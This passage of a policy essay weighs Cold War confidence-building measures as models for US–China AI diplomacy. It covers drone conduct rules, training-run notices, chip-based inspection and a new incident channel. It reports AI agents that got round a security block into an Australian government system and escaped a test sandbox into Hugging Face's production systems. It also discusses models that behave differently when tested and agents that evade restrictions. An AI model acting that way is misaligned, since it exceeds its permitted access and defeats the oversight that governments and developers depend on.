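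The Reaper flew under remote control. A craft that chooses its own manoeuvres raises a further difficulty. The 1972 agreement relies on words such as "prudence", which a programmer has to turn into a distance, a speed and a reaction time. Choosing those numbers would reopen the argument over fixed distances that the two navies never settled. A rival that learns the numbers can also exploit them. If a drone boat always turns away when another vessel comes within 500 metres, a captain can force it off course by approaching from one side, much as captains once shouldered rival ships, but with no risk of a collision. Each side would want the other to know the general rule but not the exact settings.

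A well-programmed drone would probably follow a clear rule more consistently than a pilot trying to impress his squadron. The bigger worry is the first encounter between two such systems. Scharre has compared the danger to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another faster than people can step in. Neither navy can test its software against the other's in advance, so a conduct rule for autonomous craft may have to require them to back off and call a human.

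### Notices, test results and inspections

OpenAI and the University of California's Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on AI confidence-building in 2023. In the proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shoker, Reddie and colleagues set out six measures: crisis hotlines; incident sharing; published documents that describe a model and its limits; labels that show where images and text came from; joint exercises and attempts to break models; and shared datasets and evaluations.

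Most of these measures have a Cold War precedent. Content labels are an exception, but they address the same danger of a misread signal. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his troops to surrender. It was crude and fooled few people, but a more convincing fake during a crisis could do more damage than a badly worded telegram.

A 2024 report by Ioana Puscas for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, starts from governments rather than laboratories. Its options cover both AI technology in general and particular military uses, and it stresses that many states and outside experts should help draft them. The workshop's list is easier to act on, since a company can publish a document about its model without waiting for a treaty. UNIDIR's approach takes longer but could reach countries that have no leading AI company.

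Notice of large training runs is the proposal most like a launch notice. Some governments already collect such notices at home. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ computing operations in training. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

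A government that did not send the same notice to a rival would not endanger itself as it would by hiding a missile test, because nobody is likely to mistake a training run for an attack. The notice would mainly reveal to the rival how far ahead the sender was, and in some kinds of race that knowledge makes both sides less careful. It is more like the New START data that Washington and Moscow stopped exchanging than like the launch notices they kept sending.

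A closer AI counterpart would be advance notice of activities that another country could misread. A developer that plans to test AI agents on the open internet could announce the dates and network addresses, so that anyone who noticed odd traffic would know whom to call. Armed forces could announce large drone exercises. The Vienna Document's thresholds count troops, tanks and other heavy weapons, so an exercise with 300 operators and 2,000 small drones would fall far below them.

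Observation could range from sharing test methods to opening data centres. Methods give away little. Test results reveal more, because they show what a model can do, and an inspector inside a data centre might learn how to steal or sabotage it. Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed a way to narrow what the inspector sees:

1. Each AI chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is training.
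2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run.
3. Inspectors sample some chips and check that the fingerprints match the record, on premises and equipment that both sides trust.
4. Governments track who buys advanced chips, so that nobody can train a model on a hidden stock.

The idea resembles the factory sensor that negotiators devised for the 1987 missile treaty. It would need chips with suitable software and a reliable count of those chips. Neither is easy to get from a rival that is building its own chip industry to escape American controls.

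### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first US–China commitment on military AI concerned nuclear weapons. After the presidents met near San Francisco in 2023, their governments opened official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) recounts. Horowitz and Scharre had recommended such a commitment three years earlier. The commitment names one decision, so it is much clearer than the détente-era pledge not to seek unilateral advantage. But neither government was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine, and neither can check what the other's command system does.

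The AI incident channel grew out of trade talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026 and focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. By the end of that week, the two presidents had agreed to set up the channel and a regular AI dialogue.

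The two governments announced this in parallel statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The US statement refers to "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, and dates the next exchange "by November". The Chinese statement refers to AI and dates the exchange "in November". The differences are probably harmless, but they suggest that the two sides had not worked out a detailed text together.

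Little else about the channel is public. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger it or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that this was still unclear, and found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Accounts differ on whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News in early October that he understood it was already running, but in November Bessent described it as something the two countries were still setting up.

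Chinese negotiators seem to know which details still need to be settled. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, cites a person involved in the talks on the plan to discuss concrete problems in November. It lists common definitions of serious risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what should happen if one side fails to report. The 1988 launch agreement settled roughly the same questions in a couple of pages, except for what should happen after a failure to report.

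It is doubtful whether the November dialogue took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, and the spokeswoman referred the question to another department, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026). Before leaving for Shenzhen, Bessent said the summit there would advance the dialogue (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Five days after the summit, a photo caption beside Gilad Abiri's commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin (2026) still described the next round as due in November. By early December neither government appears to have announced that a separate session had taken place. Officials may have talked privately in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange.

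The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced an understanding about military AI. Bessent gives two versions of it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026): that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The difference is large. Some ships already carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and the first version would seem to forbid this while the second would allow it. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

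A human in the chain may also help less than the wording implies. According to CCTV News, CNN revealed in September that an American AI system had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and that US forces had begun preparing to board the ship. The boarding did not go ahead after an officer looked at the report again and found that an analyst had written it with a chatbot. People were involved at every step, but the first ones trusted the AI system, and the error was caught when a later one happened to check.

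The politics around the understanding are more encouraging. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two governments were still competing, and although Beijing had cancelled military talks over Taiwan, it did not cancel the summit over the chips. But a general statement is easy to keep for a few weeks, so this is a mild test compared with New START's suspension.

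The channel's origin in trade talks could be a weakness. The September summit extended the trade truce by only two months, ABC News reported, and the truce's future seemed to depend on a meeting in Miami in mid-December. Launch notices survived the end of New START partly because they belonged to a separate agreement, but if the same officials handle tariffs and AI warnings, a collapse of the truce could interrupt the warnings as well as the trade talks. Handing the channel to duty officers elsewhere in government would reduce that risk.

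### Private developers

A Cold War government owned its missiles and commanded its warships, so it usually knew what they were doing. Companies build and run most advanced AI systems, so a government may learn of an incident late or never. This weakens communication and notification measures most, because officials can't warn another government about an incident they don't know about.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data got around a security block and entered a government system. OpenAI did not notice until August and told Australia on 10 September, according to CCTV News. EconoTimes reports that, according to the company, the agent reached non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and the company has found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, and its prime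 minister called the incident unacceptable. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's network, officials in Beijing could have suspected the CIA, and Washington could not have corrected them before OpenAI noticed the breach.

The proceedings of the Berkeley workshop anticipate this difficulty, saying that many measures will have to involve companies and that either laboratories or governments could carry them out. One way to involve companies is to make them report incidents to their own government first. A California law of 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But both periods begin only when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI took about two months to discover the one in Australia, so better monitoring inside companies might improve an incident channel more than a faster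 line between governments would.

Companies could also build confidence between themselves by telling one another how capable their models are. They would need a common measure, such as perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* places, then:

$$\text{Perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

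A model that gives the right words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

If companies agreed to limit how well their models predict ordinary text, the limit would be easy to game. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, can make a model much better at programming while leaving its prediction of ordinary text unchanged or slightly worse. A company could therefore stay within the limit as its models became more powerful. Troop thresholds in Europe had the same problem. Competitors would also have to trust the company to report its figure honestly, unless someone else could check it.

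### Incidents without a launch or a collision

American and Russian officers can check a launch notice against a radar track, and after a collision at sea, both captains at least know that it happened. By contrast, an AI agent that breaks into a network may leave only a few lines in a log. Those lines may not show who sent the agent, whether its owner intended the intrusion, or whether a third party was using a downloaded copy of someone else's model.

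Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Washington and Beijing have no common criteria for when an incident deserves a warning or for how to respond. According to EconoTimes's summary of the argument, one side could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack. This problem seriously weakens conduct rules, because a rule against an act is hard to apply when nobody can prove who committed it. It also makes the incident channel less reliable, because a guilty government has a strong incentive to claim falsely that its AI caused the incident by accident.

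A simple calculation shows how much that matters. Let *d* be the victim's initial estimate that the intrusion was deliberate, *h* the chance that a government admits to a real accident, and *f* the chance that a government behind a deliberate attack falsely calls it an accident. After such a message, the probability that the attack was deliberate is:

$$\frac{d\,f}{d\,f+(1-d)\,h}$$

Suppose *d* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.6. If attackers would lie 30% of the time, the message reduces the probability of a deliberate attack from 50% to 33%, which may not be enough to calm an angry government. If the message had to include evidence that only 5% of attackers would be able and willing to fake, the probability would fall to about 8%. Detailed logs that match the victim's own records could provide such evidence. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that the channel should carry technical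 data as well as words.

As with launch notices, silence becomes more alarming as honest messages become more reliable. In the second case, a victim that receives no message would raise its estimate to about 70%. But if a company takes two months to notice its own accident, its government would be silent during that time only because it didn't know about the accident.

AI has an advantage over missile warning because accidents seem to be common enough for officers to get practice using the channel. A month after the Australian intrusion, OpenAI agents in a safety test broke out of their sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CCTV News. Nobody can say whether a launch notice has ever prevented a war, but officers who handle a few minor AI incidents each year will learn which warnings were useful.

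### What a warning gives away

The logs that make an admission believable may also reveal how the agent broke in, what its developer was testing and how capable its newest model is. An intelligence agency might want to keep the security flaw secret for its own use. Secrecy therefore weakens notification where speed matters most. It weakens observation even more, because a rival that copies the file containing a trained model has the model, whereas a Soviet inspector could not acquire an American missile by looking at it.

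Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the two countries begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, though Chan warns that distrust could slow these exchanges, EconoTimes reports. The negotiators of 1988 solved a similar problem by letting a country name the quarter of an ocean where its submarine would launch a missile, instead of the exact launch point. An AI warning could likewise give the time, the kind of system and the networks affected, but omit the model's design and purpose. This would work better for a first alert than for the follow-up, when the victim needs to know exactly what the agent did to repair the affected systems.

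Washington's plans for observation are modest. Bessent said in New York that the United States expected to exchange best practices with China for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Laboratories can compare how they test for dangerous skills without revealing their models' scores. The exchange would build some common vocabulary, but neither government would learn from it whether the other's models were safe. China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing.

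### Fast change and more than two parties

ICBMs have changed little since 1988, so the launch agreement needed no revision to cover Russia's Sarmat missile. AI changes quickly enough to make a technical threshold out of date within a few years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today would need only 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years and about 1.6 × 10²⁴ in four, so a notification threshold of 10²⁶ would miss it. The largest companies also keep adding computing power, so the same threshold would produce more notices than anyone could usefully read.

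Rapid change in AI mainly weakens notification and any rule written around a particular technology. Supporters of AI confidence-building measures reply that flexibility is their main attraction, because governments can revise them without ratifying a new treaty. The naval agreement is a good precedent, since its first review, in 1973, took eight days to add a ban on mock attacks against civilian ships. A yearly review would probably be too slow for AI, but a standing group of technical staff could meet every few months. Thresholds based on consequences, such as entry into a government network, would also stay relevant longer than thresholds based on computing power.

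The number of parties is a separate complication. Two governments need one direct line, but ten need 45 if every pair is to have its own. Many developers also publish their models for anyone to download, so an incident could involve a Chinese model, a criminal group in a third country and a victim in a fourth. No bilateral channel would reach all of them. Conduct rules are also less effective because they don't bind groups that never agreed to them.

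The convention on reporting nuclear accidents may be a better model for reporting AI accidents than a hotline. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 until radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station two days later. By the end of October, the convention was in force, committing states to report accidents that could spread radiation abroad, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. If ten countries report through a shared office, they need ten lines instead of the 45 required to link every pair. UNIDIR's preference for broad participation also supports this approach. But a government may reasonably hope to hide an AI accident, whereas Sweden could measure the radiation from Chernobyl for itself.

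Most proposals for AI confidence-building measures begin with the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. An agreement between the two could later expand to many more states, as launch notification did under the Hague Code, but the Code's history suggests that the wider version would be weaker.

### Systems that act against their developers

When Johnson told Kosygin in 1967 that American aircraft were only going to investigate the attack on the *Liberty*, Kosygin had some reason to believe him, because Johnson commanded the aircraft. If an AI agent escapes, its country's government can truthfully say that it did not order an attack, but it can't promise what the agent will do next. Conduct rules raise a similar problem, because a captain can be punished for breaking one and will probably behave better afterwards, but an AI system that has learned to get round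 other restrictions may get round a conduct rule too.

This difference weakens conduct rules the most. It also affects observation, because a model might behave well in a shared test and differently in use, so good results would reassure a rival more than they should. Advance notification helps only with risks that the developer has foreseen. Communication holds up better, although its purpose would change. The first message would still have to establish that there was no hostile intent, but then the two sides would need to cooperate to stop the agent. That might require the victim to hand over records of its own networks and the developer's government to order a company to shut down a service that millions of people use, which diplomats could not arrange quickly by telephone.

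The usual reply is that neither government wants to lose control of AI, so both have a reason to help. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, compares the situation to the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union opposed each other on most things but both wanted to avoid a global nuclear war. He told CCTV News that no country wants AI to take over. If so, a warning about an escaped system resembles a launch notice, because the sender is also in danger.

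Hinton's argument is strongest for an extreme loss of control and weaker for the incidents that have happened so far. An agent that copies files from a rival's ministry harms the rival and may benefit the country it came from. To report the theft, that country's government would have to admit an embarrassing failure, expose a valuable company to sanctions and perhaps give up the files. Governments will probably be reluctant to use the new channel, just as Washington was reluctant to disclose its false missile alarm in 1979. As of December 2026, no public commitment required either government to report an incident within a fixed time.
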